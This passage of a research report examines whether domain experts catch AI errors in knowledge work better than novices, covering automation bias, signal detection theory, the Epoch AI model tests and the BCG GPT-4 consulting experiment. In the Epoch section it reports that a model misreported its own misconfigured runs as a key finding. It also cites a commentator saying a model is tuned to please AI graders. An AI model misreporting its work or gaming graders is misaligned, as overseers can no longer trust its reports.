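# Novice versus expert detection of errors in AI assistance for knowledge work

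## What it means to catch an AI error, and who counts as an expert

Knowledge work produces information or judgment, such as a legal brief, a market analysis or a shortlist of job candidates. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, people in these jobs have used large language models (programs that generate text by predicting which words should come next) to draft, summarize, calculate and recommend. The models make mistakes, and the usual safeguard is a person who reads the output before anyone acts on it. This works only if the reader can tell when the output is wrong. Whether someone who knows the subject is better at this than someone who doesn't, and by how much, depends on the kind of error, the conditions of the work, and what "knows the subject" means.

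In this report, an AI error is a wrong fact, source, calculation, inference or recommendation in AI output that the user could in principle have found. Overreliance is accepting wrong output, and underreliance is rejecting correct output or making it worse, which also does harm. A domain expert has trained skill in the subject of the task. A novice has little of that skill, but may be a senior manager or an expert in another field.

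### Four steps

Suppose an analyst asks a chatbot for a two-page report on the European market for cargo bikes. The draft puts sales at €400 million in 2022 and €520 million in 2025, calls this growth of 30% a year, and cites a survey by an industry institute. The sales figures are right, but the institute does not exist and the growth rate is wrong. Sales rose 30% over the three years, or about 9% a year.

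The analyst first has to decide to check the draft. If the report is due at five and the last six drafts were fine, they may read this one only for tone and forward it. Their knowledge of cargo bikes then doesn't help, because they never use it.

An analyst who does check still has to notice that something is wrong. The rise from 400 to 520 is 30%, so a quick look at the arithmetic can seem to confirm the bad sentence. Someone who knows the market is more likely to question it, since 30% annual growth for three years would have taken sales to about €880 million. The institute's name sounds plausible, but a specialist who knows the few organizations that publish on the subject might wonder why this one is unfamiliar.

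At first, the analyst often has only a vague sense that the report is too optimistic, and then has to identify what is wrong. The analyst could easily blame the 2025 sales figure, which is correct, and leave the incorrect growth rate unchanged.

Correcting the error can also fail. Dividing 30 by three gives 10% a year, which is closer but ignores compounding. Deleting the invented citation leaves the claim that relied on it unsupported. If the analyst asks the chatbot for a better source, the new one needs checking from scratch.

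Confirming either error in this example doesn't take a specialist, only a calculator for the growth rate and a search for the institute. The specialist's advantage is having a reason to check. But if the report had confused two kinds of sales that only people in the trade can tell apart, a novice could check every line and still miss the error.

The steps also affect how to read an experiment. If a researcher asks people to mark the mistakes in a document, the results cannot show whether those people would have decided to check on their own. If a researcher scores only the finished report, a bad score could come from a failure at any of the four steps. Researchers also separate discernment (how well a person tells wrong output from right) from the criterion (how much suspicion the person needs before objecting), because a reader who objects to every sentence will catch both errors in the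 cargo bike report but also reject the correct sales figures.

### Five things that go by the name of expertise

Researchers rarely measure domain skill directly. Doing so requires a test of subject knowledge or a professional qualification that closely matches the task, and both are hard to arrange for a few hundred busy people. Researchers often use substitutes instead, which may not reflect a person's actual skill.

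Years in the job are the easiest measure of expertise to collect, but an unreliable one. A partner with 25 years in tax law is a novice in maritime law, and a senior employee may have spent a decade delegating spreadsheets to other people.

Some researchers first have each participant do a similar task without AI and treat the score as a baseline. The score does reflect something the person can do, but it also reflects general ability and how hard they tried that day. It also measures producing work rather than checking it, and people who write well can still read carelessly.

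Self-rated experience costs one survey question. The answer reflects skill and confidence together, and there is no way to pull them apart afterward.

Experience with AI itself could plausibly help or hurt error detection. Heavy users may look up citations because they have learned that chatbots invent them, or they may have stopped checking after seeing several hundred good answers. People with the same amount of AI experience can have very different levels of domain skill, so a study that compares "experienced users" with beginners may not show whether knowing the subject helps. Two experiments can also find opposite effects of expertise without contradicting each other if one sorted people by seniority and the other by a test score.

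### Why fluent text is harder to check

The quality of the writing used to give readers some help in spotting errors. A person who hadn't understood a market tended to write about it badly, slightly misusing terms or leaving page numbers out of a reference. These flaws didn't prove a draft was wrong, but they accompanied errors often enough that a manager could use them to decide which drafts needed a second look.

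Language models weaken the link between polished writing and accuracy. They learned their style from large amounts of text, and they write the same even, grammatical prose whether their facts are right or wrong. A sentence naming an invented institute can still include a specific year and be punctuated correctly.

This would probably hurt novices most, since they judge a text mostly by its surface, while specialists can compare the content with what they know. But specialists also use the surface to decide what deserves their time, so fluent prose could lead them to skip a check they should have made. The size of both effects is uncertain. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes as a plausible concern that fluent, assured language conveys more confidence than the output warrants, and reports that none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

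### What automation research had found before chatbots

Psychologists spent decades studying people who supervise machines before chatbots came into wide use. Their subjects were pilots, operators of control systems, and clinicians whose software suggested a diagnosis or a drug. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, gave the field much of its vocabulary. They called overreliance "misuse" and the neglect of useful automation "disuse", and they named trust, mental workload and risk as influences on whether people use automation. They also warned that large differences between individuals make such behavior hard to predict.

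Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of searching for evidence oneself. Mosier and colleagues divided the resulting mistakes into omission and commission errors, in a definition quoted in full in *Michael is better than Mehmet* (a study of hiring software). An omission error is missing a problem because the machine failed to detect it, and a commission error is following a machine's wrong instruction. Chatbot users can make both. An analyst makes an omission error by leaving a new import tariff out of the report because the draft left it out, and a commission error by forwarding the 30% growth rate.

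In the main review of this work, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) brought together experiments on automation bias and on complacency, the failure to monitor a machine closely enough, and argued that attention lies behind both. Complacency appeared when people were multitasking and their manual tasks competed with the automated one. They concluded that both problems affected experts as well as beginners, that simple practice did not cure complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias.

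Much of this is failure at the first of the four steps. A pilot's skill at reading an instrument doesn't help if the pilot isn't looking at it.

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt's 2012 review examined what makes automation bias stronger or weaker, with a focus on healthcare. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, a patient-safety trade article, cites the review and two earlier studies for the finding that users who are confident in their own decisions are less prone to the bias. This may not mean that expertise protects against it, because people can be confident without being skilled. A confident person may resist the machine's advice when it is right as well as when it is wrong, and someone who rates their own experience highly may be independent only because they are confident.

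A bias found in experts may still be weaker in them than in other people. A later experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* identifies as the clearest estimate of automation bias, measured the difference. Twenty-seven radiologists each read 50 mammograms and assigned each one a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for such images. Beside each image they saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen it. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

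| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

With good advice, the three groups were within three points of each other, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would see no reason to prefer its senior readers. With bad advice, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still got more than half of the images wrong. Even the "inexperienced" readers were radiologists, so the experiment included no true novices, and it measured expertise by experience in the job.

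It isn't clear how well this carries over to office work. An alarm or a BI-RADS category is a narrow signal, whereas a chatbot supplies an argument along with its answer, which may persuade the reader or give them something to test. An analyst can also usually take ten minutes to look something up, unlike a pilot on approach.

### What errors look like in late 2026

The cargo bike report contains the kind of mistake that made chatbots notorious. The best current models make subtler mistakes. Some of the most detailed examples come from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress and has been testing models on its own staff's work.

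In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported a first round of tests in October, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and research planning. Each model got roughly the context that a new hire would get, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt with no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results on the points they would expect of an employee, with 100% meaning that Epoch could hand the task over. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues note that Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces of work if a person had submitted it.

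Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, again tested six models, this time newer ones, and none met the employee standard on any task either, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

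These scores are not error rates. When Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic in Epoch's style, it crammed too much into the chart, which is poor work but not an AI error in the sense used here. GPT-6 Astra did make such an error in the October round. While running a pilot experiment on other models, it set their token budget (the cap on how much text each may generate) too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then reported this as a key finding about what the tested models could do.

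A careful reader could check the 22% against the logs and still miss the error, because the figure is correct. No source is invented and the arithmetic is right, but the inference is wrong. To notice this, a reader has to know that a blank answer often means the model reached its length limit. This is domain skill in the strict sense, and neither seniority nor general carefulness would replace it.

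Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work, sees the same shift. AI ability has long had an uneven boundary, the "jagged frontier", and some tasks outside it look no harder to people than those inside. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) argues that the unevenness is no longer a matter of simple errors or hallucinations, which makes it harder to describe. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems and is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, but is poor at working out what the user wanted. These are two people's impressions. But Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason for caution about having another AI do the checking.

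Epoch's exercise shows that such errors exist and that specialists found some of them. It can't show how often specialists find them in ordinary work, because the graders knew they were judging AI output in their own field against a written list, and so had already decided to check. No novices graded the same work for comparison, and nobody knows what the graders missed.

Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making exercise from the scoring because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Some charts are still bad, and whether anyone catches them depends mainly on whether anyone still checks. Dratsch and colleagues used ten correct suggestions in a row to make their imaginary product credible, and a model in daily use can easily produce a longer run.

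## Telling wrong output from right versus distrusting everything

A test that contains only wrong outputs cannot distinguish readers who recognize errors from readers who object to everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how well people pick a faint signal out of noise, can separate the two. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying it to people who oversee AI.

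### Discernment and criterion

Suppose a reviewer reads a batch of AI outputs and either flags each one as wrong or accepts it. Wrong outputs arouse more suspicion on average, but not always, because a true sales figure can look odd and a false one can look ordinary. In the simplest version of the theory, suspicion follows two bell curves of the same width, one for correct outputs and one for wrong ones, and the reviewer flags everything above a cutoff.

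Discernment, written d', is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. The criterion, c, is the position of the cutoff, measured from the point halfway between the peaks. Researchers can't observe suspicion directly, but they can calculate d' and c from two observable rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of correct outputs flagged.

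d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a proportion into the number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. A proportion of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about +1 and 16% becomes about −1. The same change in proportion changes z more near 0% or 100% than near 50%. Improving from 50% to 60% raises z by 0.25, while improving from 89% to 99% raises it by 1.1.

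A reviewer who flags wrong and correct outputs at the same rate has a d' of zero, however many errors they catch. A reviewer's c is positive if they are reluctant to flag outputs and negative if they flag them readily.

### Three reviewers and 100 outputs

Suppose that 10 outputs in a batch of 100 are wrong, and three people review the whole batch.

| Reviewer | H | F | Errors caught (of 10) | Correct outputs flagged (of 90) | d' | c |
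|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 | 9 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Skeptical novice | 0.80 | 0.60 | 8 | 54 | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| Trusting novice | 0.20 | 0.08 | 2 | 7 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

The expert and the skeptical novice each catch eight errors, but following up the novice's flags means rechecking 62 outputs, compared with 17 for the expert. A researcher who had planted 10 errors and included no correct outputs would score both people at 80% and might conclude that expertise makes no difference.

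The same researcher would also think that the two novices differ greatly in skill, although they are equally good at telling wrong output from right. If a workshop made the trusting novice behave like the skeptical one, their hit rate would rise from 20% to 80% without any improvement in that ability. This change is blanket skepticism, in which c falls and d' stays the same.

Counting correct decisions doesn't fix the problem. The expert decides correctly on 89 of the 100 outputs, the trusting novice on about 85, and a person who accepts the whole batch without reading it on 90.

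The mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues included both correct and incorrect AI suggestions. General distrust of the AI would have made the most experienced radiologists less accurate when its suggestions were correct. It didn't, so their advantage on the incorrect ones seems to come from telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, are building a test for job candidates that mixes planted errors with true but surprising statements. To pass, a candidate has to correct the errors and leave the true statements alone. They have tried their grading rules only on simulated candidates, so there are no scores yet for real experts and novices.

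They also point out the practical difficulty that a checking task usually contains few errors. Someone who catches three out of three has a hit rate of 1, and z(1) is infinite. The usual correction adds half a hit and one error to the counts, which makes the rate 3.5/4, or 0.875. Catching two out of three gives 0.625. Missing that one error lowers d' by about 0.8, which is more than the total d' of either novice in the table, so a d' calculated from one short document is a poor measure of one person's discernment.

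### How suspicious a reviewer should be

The skeptical novice's 54 needless flags would be absurd for a batch of social media posts and might be sensible for a batch of drug doses. Peh and colleagues give the standard formula for the best cutoff, which depends on how common errors are and on what is at stake:

β = (share correct / share wrong) × (stake on a correct output / stake on a wrong output)

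The stake on a correct output is the benefit of accepting it plus the loss from flagging it by mistake. The stake on a wrong output is the benefit of catching it plus the loss from missing it. The result, β, is a likelihood ratio. The reviewer should flag an output when their level of suspicion is at least β times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a correct one.

If 10 of 100 outputs are wrong, the first fraction is 9. If the stakes are equal, β is also 9, and the reviewer should flag an output only on strong evidence. If the stake on a wrong output is nine times the stake on a right one, β falls to 1 and the best c is zero.

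In the version of the theory with equal bell curves, the best c is the natural logarithm of β, divided by d', so it is more extreme for people with little discernment. At equal stakes, the expert in the table should raise c to about 1.0, which would catch five of the 10 errors and wrongly flag about two correct outputs. The novices should raise theirs to about 3.7 and would then flag almost nothing. If the stake on a wrong output is 50 times as large, the expert should flag about 40% of the correct outputs to catch nearly every error, and the novices should flag almost everything.

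A novice who forwards all of a chatbot's work may be doing the best they can when errors do little harm, as may one who sends it all to a specialist when errors do serious harm. In both cases, their reading of the output contributes almost nothing. This is a reason not to attribute a high acceptance rate among novices to laziness before measuring their discernment.

### Why people miss rare errors

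Better AI makes errors rarer, which raises β, and people do become more reluctant to report things they seldom see. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* recounts a 2005 study in which Wolfe and colleagues had participants search displays for a target. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect.

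Specialists also miss more errors when errors are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 breast-imaging radiologists over nine months, keeping cancer at about 1% of cases. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in a laboratory session, where half of the cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six laboratory readers.

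False alarms were 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be chance. The four rates give a c of about 0.2 in the clinic and −0.3 in the laboratory, so the radiologists were more reluctant to flag when cancer was rare. But d' was also lower in the clinic, at about 1.4 against 1.8. These are rough figures from pooled readings, and the laboratory readers knew they were in a study. Still, they suggest that a stricter cutoff may not be the whole explanation.

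Another explanation is that people stop looking sooner when targets are rare. In a common account of visual search, an observer has one threshold for calling something a target and another for giving up. Rare targets lower the threshold for giving up, so observers inspect less of the display, according to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses to lapses of attention. They studied 60 people from the general population who searched for targets that appeared on either 10% or 50% of trials.

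People who review AI output may not respond in the same way, because much seems to depend on feedback. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews a set of experiments on identifying abnormal blood cells. Both novices and experts became more reluctant to report rare cells when they received feedback on their accuracy, and neither group shifted significantly without it. In some other classification tasks without feedback, people instead began to count borderline cases as the rare category. Office workers often never learn whether an output they accepted was right. That could protect them from the low-prevalence effect, or lead them to flag trivial flaws once serious ones become scarce. But the radiologists in the clinic didn't get prompt feedback on every case either, and they still missed more cancers.

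Where the effect does occur, it is hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues tried several remedies, including slower responses and two people searching together, but only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection. These bursts also raised false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

Adding reviewers doesn't always help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people who label data for AI systems miss more targets when targets are rare (the low-prevalence effect). Pooling their judgments reduced misses in most conditions, but it failed in one where targets were rare and individuals missed more than half of them. When most people miss an error, they outvote the few who notice it, so pooling increases misses.

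### What fake news research learned about distrust

Misinformation researchers were studying the difference between discernment and distrust some years before it became a question about chatbots. They usually show people true and false headlines and ask how accurate each one is. In 2019 Pennycook and Rand found that people who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of problems with tempting wrong answers, were better at telling true headlines from false ones. They concluded that people fall for fake news more because of lazy thinking than because of political bias.

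Batailler, Brannon and colleagues (2022), in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, reanalyzed the data with d' and c. (They counted a true headline judged true as a hit, so their c runs in the opposite direction from the one used here.) Reflective people were better at telling true headlines from fake ones (higher d'). They were also more inclined to call any headline fake, although this was statistically significant in only one of the two studies and in the combined data. Part of their success with fake headlines therefore came from suspicion. Political bias affected the criterion, c. People called more headlines fake when the content went against their politics, whether or not it was true, and reflective people did this as much as anyone.

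In a second reanalysis, Batailler and colleagues looked at headlines that participants had seen earlier in the experiment. Familiarity made participants more willing to accept a headline, whether true or false. It also seemed to reduce their ability to tell true from false, though that result was less consistent.

In *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026) now treat the tendency to accept whatever fits one's own views as a third factor, separate from discernment and from the overall threshold for believing things. This might matter for specialists reviewing AI output, because they have more settled opinions about their subject than novices do and could too easily accept a chatbot's answer that agrees with a mistaken one. The main studies tested political loyalties, though, and professional opinions may work differently.

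Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, illustrate the measurement problem with two imaginary studies. Participants reject 80% of false headlines and 50% of true ones in the first study, and 50% of false headlines and 20% of true ones in the second. The gap is 30 points in both studies and d' is the same, but the first group does no better than chance on true headlines and the second does no better than chance on false ones.

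Pfänder and Altay combined 67 papers with 194,438 participants and found that people told true news from false quite well, with a standardized difference of 1.12. People were also somewhat better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news. Pfänder and Altay therefore recommend testing any remedy on both true and false items. Some remedies fail that test. *Re-examining the bad news game* reports that, in most reanalyses, the training game Bad News raised suspicion without improving people's ability to tell true from false.

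The averages in these headline studies depend on which headlines researchers chose. Most of the papers took false headlines from fact-checking websites. In the three that collected fresh headlines automatically, discernment was lower and people leaned toward believing too much. Researchers who plant errors in AI output also choose what to test, and errors obvious enough to serve as clean test items may be easier to catch than those a model makes by itself.

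### Applying the measures to AI advice

Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested whether telling people to be skeptical improves their use of AI. In four experiments, 131 people sorted images, first alone and then with advice they believed came from an AI. Some sorted abstract shapes by rules they had to work out, and others judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated. The advice's accuracy started at 90%, fell in steps to 45%, and then recovered. Some participants were told to stay skeptical and check every piece of advice, and the rest got neutral instructions.

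The instruction made very little difference. Participants who received it accepted 44% of the wrong advice and 85% of the correct advice, compared with 46% and 86% for the others. If rejecting advice counts as flagging an error, d' is about 1.2 in both groups. Peters and Scharlau instead calculated d' for the image sorting itself and compared each person's two sessions. By that measure, the instruction reduced overreliance slightly at most, and the skeptical group gained less from correct advice.

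Participants' trust in the AI mattered more. Those who reported more trust gained more from correct advice and lost more from wrong advice, as one would expect if they differed mainly in their criterion. None of this compares experts with novices, since the shapes were invented and the experiment didn't recruit specialists in spotting generated pictures.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors, the domain experts, with online crowd workers on decisions about tutoring. When participants saw only the AI's suggested label, tutors were wrong on 20.6% of the questions the AI had got right, and crowd workers on 13.4%. Tutors also did worse in two of the conditions with explanations. The groups did not differ significantly without AI suggestions, so the tutors' extra mistakes seem to come from how they treated the AI rather than from weaker knowledge. On its own, this result is consistent with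 blanket skepticism among experts. Both groups' error rates on questions the AI got wrong would be needed to determine whether they also differed in telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

Researchers have also begun to count both missed errors and needless doubts about error-free work in writing tasks. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), participants reviewed an AI's plan and draft, some with prompts designed to make them think before accepting. Participants without a prompt had the most needless doubts, but the differences between conditions on that measure were not statistically significant.

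### Open-ended work and the choice to look harder

Signal detection theory works best with a list of separate items, each right or wrong, so it is harder to apply to a two-page market report. To calculate a false-alarm rate, a researcher has to decide how many correct claims the report contains, and that number depends on how finely its sentences are split. A reviewer who writes "this seems too optimistic" in the margin may have noticed that the growth rate is wrong or may simply dislike the conclusion. The formulas also give a misspelled name the same weight as a bad inference that ruins the report.

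Omissions are harder still to catch, because there is nothing on the page to flag. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, gives the example of a brief that leaves out a controlling authority, a ruling the court has to follow. It argues that finding such a gap requires redoing the tool's work, which is slightly overstated, since a lawyer who already knows the ruling will notice that it's missing. But a lawyer who doesn't know it is in the same position as a novice, and reading the brief more suspiciously won't help.

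The theory also assumes that reviewers decide based only on the suspicion an output arouses. In real work, they can look for more evidence if they think it is worth the effort. The analyst who searches for the invented institute in the cargo bike report goes from vague doubt to near certainty within a minute or two. A novice who spends half an hour checking the sources could show a higher d' than an expert who skims for thirty seconds.

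A measured d' therefore belongs to a person doing a particular task with a particular amount of effort.

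## The consulting experiment: 758 consultants and a task that GPT-4 got wrong

In 2023, 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) took part in an experiment with tasks that resembled their normal work. They had good reason to make an effort because their results could affect their bonuses. About half worked on tasks that GPT-4, then the most capable model available, did well. The rest worked on a business case that GPT-4 tended to get wrong, and consultants who could use GPT-4 solved that case less often than those who couldn't.

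*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, which circulated as a working paper from September 2023 and appeared in *Organization Science* in 2026, gives the full results. They are strong evidence that professional skill doesn't prevent overreliance on AI, but they don't show whether the more skilled consultants resisted GPT-4's error better than the less skilled ones.

The term "jagged frontier" comes from this paper and describes how uneven the abilities of language models are. GPT-4 was good at generating ideas, while some language models of the time did poorly at basic math, which most people would expect to be easy for a computer. The plan that the researchers registered before the experiment set out the conditions, outcome measures and main analyses, but it didn't include the idea of a jagged frontier.

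### How the experiment worked

The participants were volunteers and made up about 7% of BCG's consultants below management level. Most had come through a hiring process that accepts around 1% of applicants, and they were still early in their consulting careers. The researchers randomly assigned 385 of them to a set of product development tasks and 373 to the business case. Everyone first did a similar task without AI to provide a baseline. The researchers then randomly divided each half into three groups. One continued without AI, one could use GPT-4, and one could use GPT-4 and received a "prompting overview" of videos and documents on using it effectively. GPT-4 ran on a platform that recorded every prompt and reply.

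Consultants who made an honest effort earned credit for an "office contribution", which counts toward the annual bonus. The bottom 5% lost this credit, and the supervisors of the top 20% heard about their performance. A senior BCG manager confirmed that the firm's evaluations ignore how long a consultant takes, as long as the work arrives on time. Participants therefore had a reason to answer correctly but little professional reason to rush, although those working on the business case could submit early and move on.

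In the product development tasks, consultants had to invent a shoe for an underserved market and plan its launch. The 18 tasks included listing at least ten ideas, dividing the market into segments and writing a press release. Business students graded the answers from 1 to 10. The average was 4.4 without AI, 5.7 with GPT-4 and 5.9 with GPT-4 and the overview. Consultants with GPT-4 also finished more of the tasks and reached the last one about 20 minutes sooner. Design students with experience in footwear also graded the answers, and the gains from AI were slightly larger in their grades.

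No consultant did both sets of tasks, so the experiment didn't test whether people who had just seen GPT-4 succeed would notice when they moved on to a task beyond its abilities. The business case came closest to testing this, because GPT-4 could write a persuasive recommendation but was bad at choosing what to recommend.

### A spreadsheet that misled

The business case concerned Kleding, a fictional clothing company with separate brands for men, women and children. Its chief executive wanted to know which brand to invest in to increase revenue. Participants received a spreadsheet of financial data for each brand and notes from interviews with company insiders, and had up to an hour to write a recommendation of 500 to 750 words. The baseline task used the same company but asked about its sales channels.

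BCG staff and the researchers based the case on those the firm uses in job interviews. They made the spreadsheet look complete, but its figures alone pointed to the wrong brand. The interview notes supplied with the case contained details that changed what the figures meant. GPT-4 reached the wrong conclusion when given the instructions, data and interview notes together. The researchers had tested and revised the tasks several times to make sure one set suited GPT-4 and the other required human guidance.

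In an invented example of such a case, the spreadsheet shows the children's brand growing fastest, but a store manager mentions in an interview that the company moved its teenage sizes from the women's brand to the children's brand last year. Much of the growth then comes from relabeling. Someone who checks every figure against the spreadsheet will find no mistake, because the figures are correct and only the inference from them is wrong.

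This resembles GPT-6 Astra's misreading of the blank answers in Epoch AI's tests, but the Kleding documents contained everything a reader needed to correct the error. A careful novice might have found it, so the case tests whether people connect two sources of evidence more than whether they have specialist knowledge. Consultants connect evidence as part of their job, and BCG selects them partly for this skill.

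### More wrong answers, better written

BCG consultants who hadn't taken part marked each recommendation as correct or incorrect.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 129 | 119 | 125 |
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence score (1 to 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

In the two AI groups combined, about 35% of recommendations were wrong, compared with 15.5% in the control group. The success rate was 19 percentage points lower with AI, a relative drop of about 23%, although the paper's abstract describes participants with AI as 19% less likely to be correct.

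Because consultants were assigned to groups at random, about 84 or 85 of every 100 in the AI groups would probably have solved the case by themselves, but only 65 solved it with GPT-4. At least 19 in every 100 therefore could have found the right answer alone but failed to give it when they had GPT-4. They probably either didn't use what they knew or used it and then deferred to GPT-4, since lack of knowledge can't explain these failures.

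The scores alone don't show which of these explanations is right. A consultant who never opened the interview notes and one who noticed the contradiction but trusted GPT-4 anyway would both have submitted the wrong brand. The AI groups finished sooner, which could mean they checked less, but GPT-4 also saves time on writing. The researchers attribute the drop to overreliance and compare it to "falling asleep at the wheel", a phrase from an earlier experiment on recruiters.

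The overview group did worst, but this is only weak evidence that teaching people to prompt makes them easier to mislead. If the overview had no effect on accuracy, a gap at least as large as the one between the two AI groups would occur by chance about 8% of the time. That meets the loose 10% standard for statistical significance but not the usual 5% one. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the true difference between 1 point in the overview group's favor and 22 points against it.

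The same two groups differed more clearly in time. Consultants with the overview finished almost five minutes sooner than those with GPT-4 alone, a statistically significant difference. They also got slightly higher grades on the shoe tasks. The overview may have led people to hand more of the work to GPT-4, making their results depend more on the quality of its output, which would fit all three results. But the experiment didn't test this directly, and the overview was about using GPT-4 effectively, which is different from catching its errors.

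The coherence scores suggest that a second reader might not have caught the errors. BCG consultants and business students rated how clear, persuasive and well supported each recommendation was, without knowing which brand was correct. Among people who chose the wrong brand, those with GPT-4 scored about 1.4 to 1.8 points higher than those without it. Adding that to the control group's average of 5.3 for wrong answers gives a score of around 7, higher than the 6.0 average for correct recommendations written without AI.

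These estimates are imprecise, because only 20 people in the control group chose the wrong brand. But a BCG partner who decided which recommendations to recheck by how well they were argued could easily have sent back the correct ones and approved the wrong ones. The graders were judging the writing, so their scores don't show whether they would have found the error if asked to look for it.

### Did experience protect anyone?

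All 373 people were working within their own profession, so none were novices in the sense used here. Two measures might still separate more skilled consultants from less skilled ones. About half of the participants had been at BCG for a year or less, and they were about 12 percentage points less likely to recommend the right brand. Participants who had answered the baseline task correctly were about 11 points more likely to recommend it.

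It's tempting to conclude that experience helped consultants catch GPT-4's error. But the researchers calculated both figures across all three groups, including the people who worked without AI. Newcomers may simply have been worse at the case. To find out whether experience reduced the harm from AI, one would need a model like this:

correct = a + b × AI + c × newcomer + d × (AI × newcomer)

Here "AI" is 1 for people with GPT-4 and 0 for everyone else, and "newcomer" is 1 for people with a year or less at the firm. The number b is the effect of GPT-4 on longer-serving consultants, c is the gap between newcomers and longer-serving consultants when neither group has GPT-4, and d is the extra effect of GPT-4 on newcomers. If d is negative, GPT-4 harmed newcomers more, and experience gave some protection. The published analysis omits d, which amounts to assuming that GPT-4 harmed everyone equally.

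The table below shows three invented patterns. In each, half of the consultants are newcomers and two thirds have AI, roughly as at BCG.

| Invented pattern | Longer-serving, no AI | Newcomers, no AI | Longer-serving, with AI | Newcomers, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI harms both equally | 90% | 78% | 71% | 59% |
| Experience protects | 84% | 84% | 74% | 56% |
| AI harms the experienced more | 96% | 72% | 68% | 62% |

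In every row, the average is 84% without AI and 65% with AI, and the gap between newcomers and the rest is 12 points. The published figures for tenure would look about the same for all three, even though AI lowers the longer-serving consultants' score by 10 points in the second row and 28 in the third. The mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues is more informative on this question because they reported each experience group's accuracy separately for right and wrong suggestions.

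Estimating d from the BCG data would help, but the estimate would be rough. With 373 people, the experiment would have a four-in-five chance of detecting extra harm to newcomers only if that harm were at least about 25 points, so it could easily miss a moderate benefit from experience.

The measures of skill are also limited. Whether someone has spent a year at BCG is a poor guide to their earlier experience, and even the longer-serving group were early in their careers. The researchers warn that the results may differ for experienced managers. The baseline task resembled the main one, so a correct answer could reflect business skill or just a habit of reading interview notes carefully. In the same analysis, native English speakers were about 10 points less likely to be correct. It is implausible that knowing English makes people worse at business, so the figure for tenure should also be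 interpreted with caution.

On the shoe tasks, consultants who scored in the bottom half at baseline gained the most from AI, though the top half also gained. This shows who benefits from good output but doesn't show who rejects bad output. The researchers contrast their result with work by Otis and colleagues on small business owners in Kenya, where high performers benefited from AI advice and low performers tended to do worse. The stronger owners may have been better at deciding which advice to follow, or they may have had more money and time to act on it.

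### When consultants questioned GPT-4

The recorded conversations offer some evidence of what the consultants did before they accepted a wrong answer. *3 ways to use AI*, an MIT Sloan article by Walsh, describes a companion study of 244 junior consultants who could use GPT-4 for the same kind of case. The two AI groups in the main experiment also totaled 244 people. The researchers used the logs and follow-up interviews to sort the consultants in the companion study by how they worked.

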